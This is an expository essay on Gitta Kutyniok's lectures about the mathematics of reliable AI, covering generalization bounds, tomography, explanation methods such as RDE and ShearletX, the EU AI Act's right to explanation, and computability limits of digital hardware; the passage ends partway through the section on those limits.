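# Gitta Kutyniok's keynotes and lectures on the mathematics of reliable AI

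## The 2022 congress lecture and the mathematics it introduced

Gitta Kutyniok is a mathematician at LMU Munich, where she holds the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. She came to the subject from applied harmonic analysis, the study of how to break signals and images into simple building blocks, and helped develop shearlets, which are building blocks suited to images with sharp edges. In her lectures on artificial intelligence, she asks why deep learning is successful but comes without guarantees, and what mathematicians can do about it. She groups the missing guarantees under the term "reliability", which covers safety, security, privacy and responsibility.

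In June 2021 she gave a plenary lecture, "The Mathematics of Deep Learning", at the 8th European Congress of Mathematics in Portorož, Slovenia. In her abstract for the congress's *Book of Abstracts*, she wrote that most research on deep networks is empirical and that a comprehensive mathematical foundation is missing, a complaint she repeats in her later talks. *An introduction to the mathematics of deep learning* (Kutyniok, 2023) is the written version of the lecture, published in the congress proceedings.

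Kutyniok gave the better-known lecture, "The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence", at the International Congress of Mathematicians, held online in July 2022. It was an invited sectional lecture, though people sometimes call it a plenary. The sectional schedule in the International Mathematical Union's *Virtual ICM 2022* lists her in Room 8 on Tuesday 12 July, under Section 15, Numerical Analysis and Scientific Computing, and the Union's plenary programme does not list her. Her talk's 45-minute length is also consistent with a sectional lecture, since the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics gives the same length for another lecture in that slot, while a plenary the next day had an hour.

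Kutyniok posted a survey to accompany the talk in March 2022, four months before the congress. The survey is the best place to learn the mathematics she assumes in all her later lectures.

### The charge of alchemy

Kutyniok (2022) begins her argument in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* with a remark by Ali Rahimi of Google. While accepting a test-of-time award for a paper at NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference, he said that "Machine learning has become a form of alchemy". She agrees, arguing that engineers spend a long time searching for a suitable network design, train it by delicate trial and error, and have no bound on how wrong the trained network can be.

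Within days, Rahimi's co-author Benjamin Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that for the two of them the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments like those in physics, along with some simple theorems, and had not meant "alchemy" as an insult. Rahimi's "alchemy" remark is therefore good evidence that practitioners felt they did not understand their own tools, but weaker evidence that they were asking for mathematicians' help.

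Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejected the charge. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he points out that the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the airplane before the theory of flight. He adds that the field once dropped neural networks for more than ten years, largely because nobody could prove that their training would converge, and that this was a serious mistake. His argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants theory to come before invention, but a weaker one to someone who wants a guarantee before a network steers a car, which is the demand Kutyniok emphasizes.

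Kutyniok gives the example of a traffic sign with a few stickers on it. A driver can still read the sign easily, but the network in an autonomous vehicle reaches an entirely wrong decision. Researchers call inputs like this, where a small change drastically alters the output, adversarial examples. Kutyniok considers it evident that only a profound mathematical approach can deal with such failures. She does not argue the point further, and none of the theorems in the survey concerns this kind of robustness.

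### From a neuron to a trained network

An artificial neuron is a small function. It takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a number b called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function ρ, the activation function:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − b)

The most common choice of ρ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, the input (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the neuron returns 4. The input (0, 1) gives 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, so the neuron returns 0.

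A deep neural network arranges many neurons in layers and feeds the output of each layer into the next. Written out, it is one long composed function:

Φ(x) = T_L ρ(T_{L−1} ρ(… ρ(T₁(x))))

Each T is an affine map, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then adds a vector of biases, and L is the number of layers. Without the activation function between layers, the network would reduce to a single affine map, however many layers it had.

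To use such a network, one starts with examples, such as photographs of traffic signs with their correct labels, and splits them into training data and test data. One then chooses the architecture, which includes the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers as small as possible. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces this error fastest. With millions of examples, each full step would take too much computation, so in practice each step uses only a few examples picked at random (stochastic gradient descent). The test data are used only after training, to check how well the network does on examples it was not trained on.

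### Where the error comes from

Suppose that a true function g lies behind the data. Let R(Φ) be the risk of a network Φ, meaning its squared distance from g averaged over all possible inputs, and let Rₘ(Φ) be the same average over the m training examples only. For the trained network Φ⁰, chosen from a class of networks with a given architecture, Kutyniok gives this bound:

R(Φ⁰) ≤ (Rₘ(Φ⁰) − inf Rₘ(Φ)) + 2 sup |R(Φ) − Rₘ(Φ)| + inf R(Φ)

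Here inf and sup stand for the smallest and largest values over the class. The true risk of the trained network exceeds its training risk by at most the largest gap between the two anywhere in the class. The first term, the optimization error, is the difference between that training risk and the lowest training risk any network in the class could reach. This lowest training risk exceeds the lowest true risk by at most the same gap, which explains the factor 2 in the middle term, the generalization error. The last term, the approximation error, is the true risk of the best network the architecture allows.

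Each term gives a research question, and the three are in very different states.

The approximation error depends on expressivity, which is how well networks of a given architecture can approximate a target at best. This area has the most theorems. The classical universal approximation theorem states that a network with a single hidden layer can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded closed region, but it gives no limit on the number of neurons. A later result by Dmitry Yarotsky relates the error to the size of the network. For functions of d variables with s continuous derivatives, ReLU networks with C non-zero weights and biases reach an error of order C^(−s/d). If s = 2, halving the error takes about twice as many parameters when d = 2 and about 2⁵⁰ times as many when d = 100. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Photographs have far more than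 a hundred pixels, so the theorem alone cannot explain why networks handle them so well.

The optimization error comes from training. Stochastic gradient descent has convergence guarantees when the error surface is convex, shaped like a single bowl. The error surface of a neural network has many valleys, yet the method usually ends in a good one. In 2022, most of the theory dealt with shallow networks.

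Kutyniok describes generalization, the performance of a trained network on new data, as perhaps the least explored area and the hardest. By a standard bound, the generalization error is at most √((V + log(1/δ))/m) with probability 1 − δ, where m is the number of training examples and V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how rich the class of networks is. For a class with V of one million and ten thousand training examples, the bound is about 10, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Large networks nevertheless do well on new data. In experiments, the test error rises as a network approaches the size at which it fits the training data exactly, then falls as the network grows beyond that size, a pattern known as double descent.

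She adds explainability as a fourth to these three, although it has no term in the bound. The task is to find which features of an input led a trained network to its decision, without any record of the network's training. She returns to her group's method for this, the rate-distortion explanation, in her later keynotes.

The bound applies to risk, which is an average. A network can have a tiny average error and still fail badly on a small set of unusual inputs, such as the traffic sign with stickers. Even a complete theory of all three terms would therefore not give the guarantee that the opening of the survey calls for.

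### Tomography with a missing wedge

The other half of the survey's programme uses AI to solve mathematical problems. The main example is the inverse problem of recovering an unknown object f from indirect measurements g = Kf, where K describes the measuring process. In computed tomography, f is the density of a slice through the body, and K is the Radon transform, which adds up that density along the straight path of each X-ray.

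Such problems are often ill-posed, meaning that several images may fit the data or a little noise may change the answer greatly. The classical remedy is to look for an image that fits the measurements and also has a low penalty, where more plausible images get lower penalties. Sparse regularization gives a low penalty to images that need only a few building blocks, such as shearlets.

A shearlet is a small, elongated wave. At scale j it is about 2^(−j) wide and 2^(−j/2) long (roughly 1/256 by 1/16 at j = 8), and shearing tilts it in different directions. These proportions suit curved edges because a short piece of a smooth curve departs from a straight line by about the square of its length. Kutyniok and Wang-Q Lim proved in 2011 that shearlets are close to optimal for "cartoon-like" images, which consist of smooth regions bounded by a smooth curve. With N shearlets, the error shrinks like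 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor. Older wavelets, which have no preferred direction, do worse. Kutyniok also cites a theorem that neural networks of comparable size match this rate almost exactly. This expressivity result establishes that such networks exist, but not whether training finds them.

The task becomes much harder when the scanner cannot measure the object from every angle, as happens in electron tomography, dental imaging and some breast scans. An edge shows up clearly in the data only if some measured ray runs along it. When a range of angles is missing, the edges in those directions cannot be recovered stably from the measurements, so a reconstruction method has to fill them in using other information.

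In *Deep Microlocal Reconstruction for Limited-Angle Tomography*, Andrade-Loarca, Kutyniok and colleagues (2021) recover the edges that the missing angles hide. A shearlet-based network first finds the position and direction of the visible edges in the measured data, and an exact mathematical rule translates these into edges in the image. Two networks are then trained together, one to complete the missing edges and the other to reconstruct the image using a built-in formula for the Radon transform. Kutyniok calls this mixture of physical models and learning "uniting the best of both worlds" in Research in Bavaria's *LMU Munich* profile.

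The figure in the congress survey shows an original image and two reconstructions for a missing angle of 40 degrees, one by sparse regularization with shearlets and one by the hybrid method. Kutyniok writes that the hybrid method significantly outperforms the classical one, but the figure shows only one example and gives no error values. Andrade-Loarca and colleagues, who trained their networks on artificial shapes and tested them on real brain scans, report two standard scores: structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, in decibels). Higher is better for both.

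| Method | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection (the traditional formula) | 0.44 | 14.53 |
| Sparse regularization with shearlets | 0.76 | 22.29 |
| Total variation (another classical penalty) | 0.83 | 23.09 |
| Reconstruction network alone | 0.86 | 25.55 |
| Network with edge information | 0.95 | 29.80 |

The hybrid method's mean squared error is between five and six times smaller than that of shearlets, an improvement of 7.5 decibels. More than half of that improvement comes from the edge information, since the reconstruction network alone improves on shearlets by only 3.3 decibels. Total variation beat shearlets on both scores in the table, so the survey's figure did not use the strongest classical competitor. The geometry is described a little loosely, with the angular gap given as a 40-degree wedge in some places and as 80 degrees in others.

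Neither the figure nor the table measures reliability in Kutyniok's sense. The scores are averages over one set of scans, and the study gives no bound on the error for a new patient and does not test the method on deliberately disturbed data. Andrade-Loarca and colleagues find it remarkable that their method recovers edges that, in theory, have no measurable effect on the data. This also means that those edges come from what the network learned from artificial shapes. In a related experiment with only 40 viewing angles, the reconstructions had almost no texture, and they suspected that the training images were the cause. A radiologist would want to know which parts of the image come from the scanner's measurements and which come from the network.

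The theory for the survey's second application, partial differential equations, has the same gap. Engineers often have to solve one equation repeatedly for different values of many parameters, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Kutyniok and co-authors proved that a network of only polynomial size can represent the map from parameters to solutions, which settles the question of approximation error. She describes the analysis of training and generalization in this setting as out of reach for now, and relies on numerical experiments, which look encouraging.

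### Seven open problems

The survey closes with seven problems, taken from Berner, Grohs, Kutyniok and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*:

1. What does depth contribute?
2. Which features of an architecture affect performance?
3. Why does stochastic gradient descent find good local minima although the problem is not convex?
4. Why do large networks not overfit, that is, fit the training data so closely that they fail on new data?
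5. Why do networks do well in very high dimensions?
6. Which features of the data do deep networks learn?
7. Can networks replace highly specialized numerical algorithms in the natural sciences?

The seventh has seen the clearest progress as of 2026, at least in performance. In 2022, a deep network trained on synthetic data won the Helsinki Tomography Challenge, working from views that covered as little as 30 degrees. *Revisiting ΨDONet* (2025) describes another hybrid method for limited-angle data, which matches or slightly improves on the quality of an earlier version with far fewer learned parameters. "Replace" may be the wrong word, though, because ΨDONet grew out of a classical iterative algorithm whose steps became the layers of a network.

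Researchers have proved theorems on the third and fourth problems, mostly for simplified cases. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song proved in 2019 that gradient descent fits the training data if the network is wide enough, and statisticians have worked out when overfitting does no harm in linear models. Theorists have found functions that deep networks represent far more compactly than shallow ones, which partly answers the first problem, and have begun to describe which features small networks learn in training. The second and fifth problems are so broad that it is hard to say what would count as solving them.

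### What the talk added

The International Mathematical Union put recordings of all the congress talks on its YouTube channel, as Mathematics Münster's *Virtual ICM 2022* (2022) notes. The chapter list in Class Central's *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* shows that Kutyniok's 45-minute lecture had no separate chapter on optimization or on expressivity, the longest of the survey's four theoretical parts. The survey discusses shearlets in its theory of networks, while the lecture covers them in the part on imaging, immediately before the tomography example.

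The talk adds two things to the survey. In the part on generalization, Kutyniok presented a result on graph neural networks, which work on data in the form of nodes and links, instead of the survey's general bound. Near the end, after the successes with differential equations, she turned to "a serious problem", computability on digital machines, which the survey does not cover. The survey's seven problems are all questions that more research might answer, but Kutyniok warned in July that for some problems no algorithm on a digital computer can deliver a solution with guaranteed accuracy, however good the theory becomes.

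## Keynotes on guarantees and explanations, 2022 to 2024

In September 2022, two months after the congress, Kutyniok gave the lecture *Reliable AI: Dream or Reality?* (2022) at a summer school on physics and AI at LMU Munich. In 2024 she gave *Reliability of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) at a mathematics colloquium in Barcelona in March and the keynote *Reliable AI: Successes, Challenges, and Limitations* (2024) at FedCSIS, a computer science conference in Belgrade, in September. Much of the mathematics in these lectures, including the four research questions, comes from the congress lecture, but she now presents it as something that lawmakers and the public need. Of the four questions, she covers only explainability in detail in 2022, and explainability and generalization in 2024.

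### From certificates to the AI Act

In Munich, Kutyniok listed five weaknesses of deep networks: robustness, explainability, heavy dependence on data, restriction to a specific task, and reasoning. She then set a goal, "Introduce Certificates for AI Technology!" A certificate would need bounds for the generalization error, a reliable explanation method, and an understanding of fundamental problems, by which she mainly means the limits of digital hardware. She wrote on her robustness slide that heuristic approaches do not meet certification standards.

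The requirements for a certificate do not include robustness, although it comes first in the list of weaknesses. A bound on the generalization error does not ensure robustness, because it limits only the average error.

By the Belgrade keynote, Kutyniok had sorted the problems into four kinds, each with an example: safety (accidents involving robots), security (hacking into AI systems), privacy (violations involving health data) and responsibility (black-box and biased decisions). The theorems in that talk concern only safety and responsibility.

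Kutyniok's political references also changed. In 2022 she cited the German government's AI strategy and the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. In 2024 she paired the Act with the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 governments had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In her abstract for FedCSIS, *Reliable AI* (2024), she calls the lack of reliability a major drawback worldwide, particularly in light of the Act and the Hiroshima process. In the 2024 slides, she replaced the call for certificates with a broader aim, to "derive a profound mathematical understanding".

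The Belgrade slides also include a "Right to Explain" among the legal requirements that future AI should fulfil. Article 86(1) of the AI Act contains such a right. It applies when an organisation makes a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk systems in Annex III, which includes areas such as hiring, education and credit, except those for critical infrastructure.

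As of late 2026, it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the right to explanation before December 2027. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page still includes the right, in a different chapter from the high-risk obligations. The right's own start date therefore seems to have passed, but the right depends on a category of systems whose rules do not yet apply.

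Even then, the right may add little. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it is secondary to the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It also requires less than Kutyniok does. A bank would have to tell a rejected applicant the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the wording does not require a proof that this account is faithful to what the network computed.

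### A guarantee for graph networks

The classical bound in the congress survey shows why general theory cannot yet supply the first part of a certificate. In the earlier example, the bound came to 10, which is useless. Accepting a larger probability δ that the bound fails hardly helps, because log(1/δ) is only about 3 at δ = 0.05, while the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is 1,000,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take a hundred million training examples instead of ten thousand.

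In the 2024 talks, Kutyniok turned to a narrower question about graph neural networks, one that she and her co-authors could answer. Each node of a graph, such as an atom in a molecule, carries one or more numbers, which together form a signal. The network often has to process graphs that were not in its training data and have a different number of nodes. A network is transferable if it behaves similarly on two graphs that represent the same phenomenon.

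The filters in these networks use the graph Laplacian, Δ = D − W, where W contains the weights of the links and D the total weight at each node. The Laplacian compares each node with its neighbours. If a node has the value 5, its two neighbours have 3 and 4, and both links have weight 1, the result at that node is (5 − 3) + (5 − 4) = 3. The eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of the Laplacian are the graph's basic wave patterns, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are their frequencies. One could build a filter by choosing a separate factor for each pattern, but a small change to the graph can alter the patterns greatly, and the filter would then act differently. Kutyniok and her co-authors instead let the factor depend only on the frequency:

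g(Δ)f = Σ g(λⱼ)⟨f, uⱼ⟩uⱼ

Here ⟨f, uⱼ⟩ is the amount of pattern j in the signal f, and g determines how much the filter strengthens or weakens each frequency.

Levie, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of Spectral Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, count two graphs as representing the same phenomenon if both are samples of one continuous space, as when two meshes of different fineness approximate the same surface. To compare them, one starts with a signal on the continuous space, samples it onto both graphs, runs the same network on each, and interpolates the two outputs back to the space. For a single filter, the theorem is in words:

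transferability error of the filter ≤ transferability error of the Laplacian + consistency error

The consistency error is what a signal loses through sampling and interpolation. In Belgrade Kutyniok gave the result for whole networks only in this verbal form. In Barcelona she gave the full bound on the difference between the two outputs:

2(LD√dim + L + 1)δ

L is the number of layers, D limits how steeply a filter's factor can change with frequency, and dim is the number of independent wave patterns in the permitted frequency range. δ is redefined here as an upper limit on both errors on the right of the verbal inequality. With L = 3, D = 1 and dim = 100, the bracket is 30 + 3 + 1 = 34, so the bound is 68δ. For an input signal of size 1, that is 0.68 at δ = 0.01, which would be too large for most purposes, and 0.068 at δ = 0.001, which might be acceptable. For graphs whose nodes are a random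 sample of the space, the Laplacian's error shrinks like one over the square root of the number of nodes, so reducing the bound from 0.68 to 0.068 takes roughly a hundred times as many nodes.

The constant on the slide differs from the one in the preprint by Levie and colleagues, which is (LD√dim + 2L + 2)δ, or 0.38 for the first example. Their proof bounds the distance between each graph's output and the continuous version, and the two distances must then be added. For a network without pooling (merging groups of nodes), the sum gives the constant on the slide, so the slide appears to be right and the preprint seems to have lost a factor of 2.

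However, the slide does not mention that the bound is for networks without biases whose layers do not amplify the signal. If each layer can double the signal, the bound for a three-layer network becomes eight times as large, rising from 0.068 to 0.54.

In Belgrade Kutyniok called this "a complete analysis of this subproblem of generalization". The subproblem is small, because the theorem guarantees that a network treats two graphs alike but not that it is right about either of them. A network that always returned zero would satisfy the guarantee. Levie and colleagues stress that the property needs no training, which also means that it cannot be used to tell a good network from a bad one. They argue that a continuous space is a natural assumption for meshes and molecules, but for citation networks they only postulate one. A user who doesn't know the space cannot calculate δ.

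Experiments support the idea. Levie and colleagues trained two networks on images of handwritten digits at one fine resolution and tested them on coarser ones. The network with frequency-based filters lost accuracy more slowly than the one that combines the values of neighbouring nodes directly. A separate group, Nilsson and Bresson, also found in *An Experimental Study of the Transferability of Spectral Graph Networks* (2020) that frequency-based networks did well on tasks with graphs of different sizes. The Belgrade slides also list a 2023 bound on the generalization error itself for another class of graph networks, which comes closer to what a certificate needs.

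### Explaining a "monkey"

The second part of a certificate is a reliable explanation of individual decisions. In Kutyniok's example, a network classifies a picture as a monkey with a score of 0.97, and the explanation should identify which parts of the picture led to that score.

On her slide, Alice has the full picture x and sends Bob only a set S of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random, which gives a new picture y, and runs the same network on it. The score is now 0.91, so the network still recognises a monkey, and the pixels in S must contain most of what it needed. The distortion for this completion is half the squared difference between the scores:

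½(0.97 − 0.91)² = ½ × 0.0036 = 0.0018

A single random completion could be unrepresentative, so the distortion D(S) of the set is the average over all completions. The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε, and a rate-distortion explanation (RDE) marks the pixels in such a set. The name comes from data compression, where the goal is also to find how little information is enough for a given quality.

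Finding the smallest set is extremely hard. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets. Kutyniok and her co-authors proved that deciding whether some set of at most k pixels suffices is NP^PP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Here even checking a proposed set is hard, because it depends on how the network responds to an enormous number of random completions. NP^PP combines the difficulty of searching with that of checking.

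Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general. Marking all d pixels is always a valid answer, at most d times larger than the minimum. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows that approximating the minimum to within a factor of d^(1−α) is NP-hard for any α between 0 and 1, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better factor than this trivial answer unless P = NP. These are worst-case results. The proof uses artificial networks built around hard logic problems, and the task may well be easier for a network trained on photographs.

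In practice, the group gives every pixel a relevance score sᵢ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A score of 0.3 mixes 30% of the original pixel with 70% noise. Gradient descent then looks for scores that make

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁

small, where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the scores and a larger λ forces more of them towards zero. Even D(s) is only an approximation, since Macdonald and colleagues treat the values in each layer as if they followed a bell curve.

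The Belgrade slides describe this version as computable and open to "rigorous mathematical performance analysis". One can test an RDE explanation afterwards by keeping the marked pixels, randomising the others and checking how the score changes. But the method is not guaranteed to find anything close to the smallest set, and Macdonald and colleagues themselves call it a heuristic. It would not qualify for a certificate by the standard on Kutyniok's robustness slide.

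### How RDE compares with other methods

Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven other methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, on two sets of images. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and the network they explained classified 99% of its test images correctly. STL-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, and the network reached 93.5%. From each set they took 50 test images, five per class. They started with a random picture, restored the original pixels in the order of relevance each method gave, and recorded how quickly the distortion fell. They averaged the results over 512 random pictures per image for MNIST and 64 for STL-10.

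On MNIST, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. On STL-10, RDE did best while a small share of the pixels had been restored, but other methods did better later. Macdonald and colleagues consider this natural for a method designed to find a few decisive pixels.

The test favours RDE, however, because it scores every method on distortion, which only RDE is designed to minimize. It is good evidence that the heuristic keeps distortion low, but it doesn't show whether low distortion is the right definition of a good explanation. The test also used only fifty images, and no one tested whether the explanations helped people predict or correct the network's mistakes.

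Kutyniok herself raises a more basic objection. A monkey's face surrounded by random noise looks like nothing in the network's training data, so the network's response may reveal little about how it handles real photographs. Her slides suggest using a second network to fill the gaps with plausible content. Her own group is divided on this approach. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses plain noise instead because a filling network can hide what matters. If that network always fills the space next to a traffic light with a car, the car will seem irrelevant even when the classifier depends on it.

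### The diaper and the screw

CartoonX, a method by Kolek and colleagues, applies the RDE mask to wavelets, the building blocks of an image, instead of to pixels. A few wavelets can cover a large smooth area, while sharp detail takes many. Since CartoonX keeps as few wavelets as possible, any fine detail left in the explanation is probably important to the classifier, and blurred areas probably are not.

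In all three talks, Kutyniok shows two mistakes by a small image classifier. It labels a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and the CartoonX picture seems to show a man holding a baby. It labels a photograph of a man in a striped sweater, taken from behind, as "screw". CartoonX keeps the stripes, which look like the thread of a screw.

These are ordinary errors on photographs nobody had tampered with, made by a network that gets about a third of its test images wrong. The Munich and Barcelona slides present them as adversarial examples, while the Belgrade slides call them simply "wrong decisions". The explanations also depend partly on the viewer's interpretation. Kolek and colleagues write only that the network has "possibly" linked diapers with babies and babies with the man's pose. The paper reports no test of this, such as changing the pose to see whether the network's answer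 changes. Several of its CartoonX pictures offer no recognisable explanation. CartoonX is also slow, taking 45 seconds per image compared with half a second for a common alternative.

RDE can be applied to sound as well as pictures. In Munich, Kutyniok used it on a network that recognises musical instruments to test whether the strength of each frequency or its phase (the position of the wave in its cycle) mattered more, which a heat map over pixels could not show. For guitars, the importance was 0.0 for strength and 0.999 for phase, while for strings it was 1.0 for strength and 0.0 for phase.

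The successor to CartoonX comes closest to an explanation method that is itself reliable. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) found CartoonX's blurry areas hard to interpret and replaced wavelets with shearlets, which suit edges better. They also showed how badly an explanation can go wrong by letting a pixel mask vary freely on a photograph of a barn. The mask formed the outline of a second barn that was not in the photograph. The classifier responded to this outline, so the mask scored well even though it explained nothing.

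For idealised continuous images, they prove that the shearlet mask in their method, ShearletX, can weaken or remove edges but cannot create new ones. They prove a similar result for wavelets. The "baby" in the CartoonX picture therefore probably got its shape from edges already in the photograph, with the details that identified the dog removed. On 500 real digital images, ShearletX produced few false edges, though somewhat more than very smooth masks do. The theorem rules out one way an explanation can mislead, but it does not establish that the remaining edges are the reason for the decision.

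### Asking the AI for its reasons

Two of the five weaknesses on the Munich list are out of date. Kutyniok wrote there that a network should be trainable for multiple tasks and able to reason, and asked whether fundamental limitations prevented this. Neural networks on digital hardware can do both. In 2022, language models such as GPT-3 could already translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each. As of 2026, general-purpose models also solve hard problems in mathematics and programming that take many steps of reasoning. The 2024 slides no longer include the list.

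Kutyniok's complaint about explainability has held up better. Her long-term vision in all three talks is that people should be able to ask an AI why it made a decision, as they would ask a person. In Munich she wondered whether connecting deep learning with language processing could achieve this. On the surface it has, since current models write out their reasoning step by step and answer follow-up questions about it.

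However, the written reasoning is also an output of the network, and there is no guarantee that it identifies what caused the answer. In Belgrade, Kutyniok wrote that an explanation method must itself be reliable, and a model's own account can be clear and plausible without meeting that standard.

RDE identifies only which parts of the input suffice for the output, and a person still has to interpret the result. But anyone with access to the network can check that result by randomising the rest of the input, which isn't possible with a fluent written explanation.

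## The argument that digital hardware limits AI, 2022 to 2026

Kutyniok's warning at the 2022 congress rests on a theorem she proved with Holger Boche, an information theorist at the Technical University of Munich, and Adalbert Fono, a mathematician at LMU. They posted the proof in February 2022 in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022). On 3 March she lectured on *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) in a London Mathematical Society series. Over the next few years she drew a broader conclusion, writing on her Belgrade slides in 2024, "Reliability for certain problem settings requires novel hardware!"

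### What a computer can do with real numbers

A number such as π has infinitely many digits, but a digital computer can store only finitely many. The standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which works step by step on discrete symbols and has unlimited time and memory. A real number is computable if some Turing machine can approximate it to any requested accuracy, returning a fraction within 2^(−m) of the number when given m. Both π and √2 are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are far fewer Turing machines than real numbers.

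A function f is computable if a single algorithm can turn approximations of x into approximations of f(x), to any accuracy requested. The algorithm may read as many digits of x as it needs, but it must eventually stop and give an answer. Doubling is computable because an approximation of x to within 1/2000 gives 2x to within 1/1000. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 is not computable. If x is exactly 0, the algorithm reads 0.000… and can never rule out that x is slightly negative. For the same reason, no algorithm can decide whether two computable numbers are equal, although an algorithm can always confirm that they differ if they do.

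Boche and his co-authors use a weaker requirement, Banach–Mazur computability, under which f only has to turn every computable sequence of inputs into a computable sequence of outputs. This makes a negative result stronger, because a single-valued function that fails this requirement also fails the usual, stricter ones.

### The inverse-problem theorem

The theorem concerns inverse problems of the form y = Ax + e, where x is the unknown image, A is an m × N matrix describing the scanner, e is noise, and there are fewer measurements than unknowns (m < N). Two standard forms of sparse regularization use ‖x‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, as the penalty. Basis pursuit solves

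minimize ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε

and the square-root lasso solves

minimize λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂

Boche and colleagues prove that no Banach–Mazur computable function solves basis pursuit to within a distance of 1/4, or the lasso to within 1/8, on all inputs with ‖y‖ ≤ 1 and ‖A‖ ≤ K, where K is any number above a certain constant. The theorem therefore rules out even fairly coarse accuracy. It applies when N is at least 2, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/4 in basis pursuit and any fixed rational λ between 0 and 5/4 in the lasso. Some inputs have several solutions, and the theorem holds whichever solution is chosen for each A and y.

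As an illustration, take two unknowns and one exact measurement, a simplified version of the construction in the proof:

minimize |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1

The cheapest solution uses only the unknown with the larger coefficient.

| a₁ | a₂ | Solution (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000001 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1.000001 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) or any mixture |

A machine that has read five decimals of each coefficient has 1.00000 for both. It can read more digits, but if the coefficients are equal, their digits never differ, and it eventually has to answer without determining which row applies. If it answers (0.5, 0.5), which is correct for a tie, it will give the same answer for inputs that match on every digit it has read but have the solution (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the error is about 0.7. Any other answer would be off by at least that much for one of these inputs,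 because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about 1.4 apart.

The proof uses the halting problem to show that a Turing machine cannot get around this by analysing the program that supplies the digits. For any given computer program, let a₂ = 1, and let a₁ be 1 + 2^(−q) if the program halts after q steps and exactly 1 if it never halts. Running the program for k steps is enough to approximate a₁ to within 2^(−k), since 1 is that close if the program has not halted by then. If a reliable solver existed and its answer for an exact tie were far from (1, 0), its output would be near (1, 0) if the program halts and far from it otherwise, so the output could be used to determine whether the program ever halts. (If the answer for a tie is near (1, 0), the same argument works with the roles of a₁ and a₂ swapped.) Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

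The theorem also affects classical iterative methods, which improve an image step by step and often provably converge. Boche and colleagues deduce that no algorithm can, for every input, both set up such a method and stop it within a guaranteed distance of the solution. Engineers use stopping rules that usually work, such as checking whether ‖x‖₁ has nearly stopped changing. In the first row of the table, (0, 1) has a penalty only a millionth higher than the best solution's, so such a rule could accept it.

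They also show that a barrier remains, with an error of at least 1/10, even when every problem in the input set is "well-conditioned". This is less alarming than it sounds, because the term normally means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the solution, whereas their measure compares only the closest members of two solution sets. At a tie, every mixture is a solution, including points near (1, 0) and points near (0, 1), so the measure does not capture the jump between them.

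### How far the theorem reaches

The basic idea came from another group, Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and Verner Vlačić, who developed it in *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021). Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Hansen applied it to training neural networks. According to Boche and colleagues, who present their own theorem as a supplement, Colbrook and his co-authors also cover randomised algorithms. For any K above 2, they construct sets of inverse problems on which every training algorithm produces networks with at most K − 1 correct digits.

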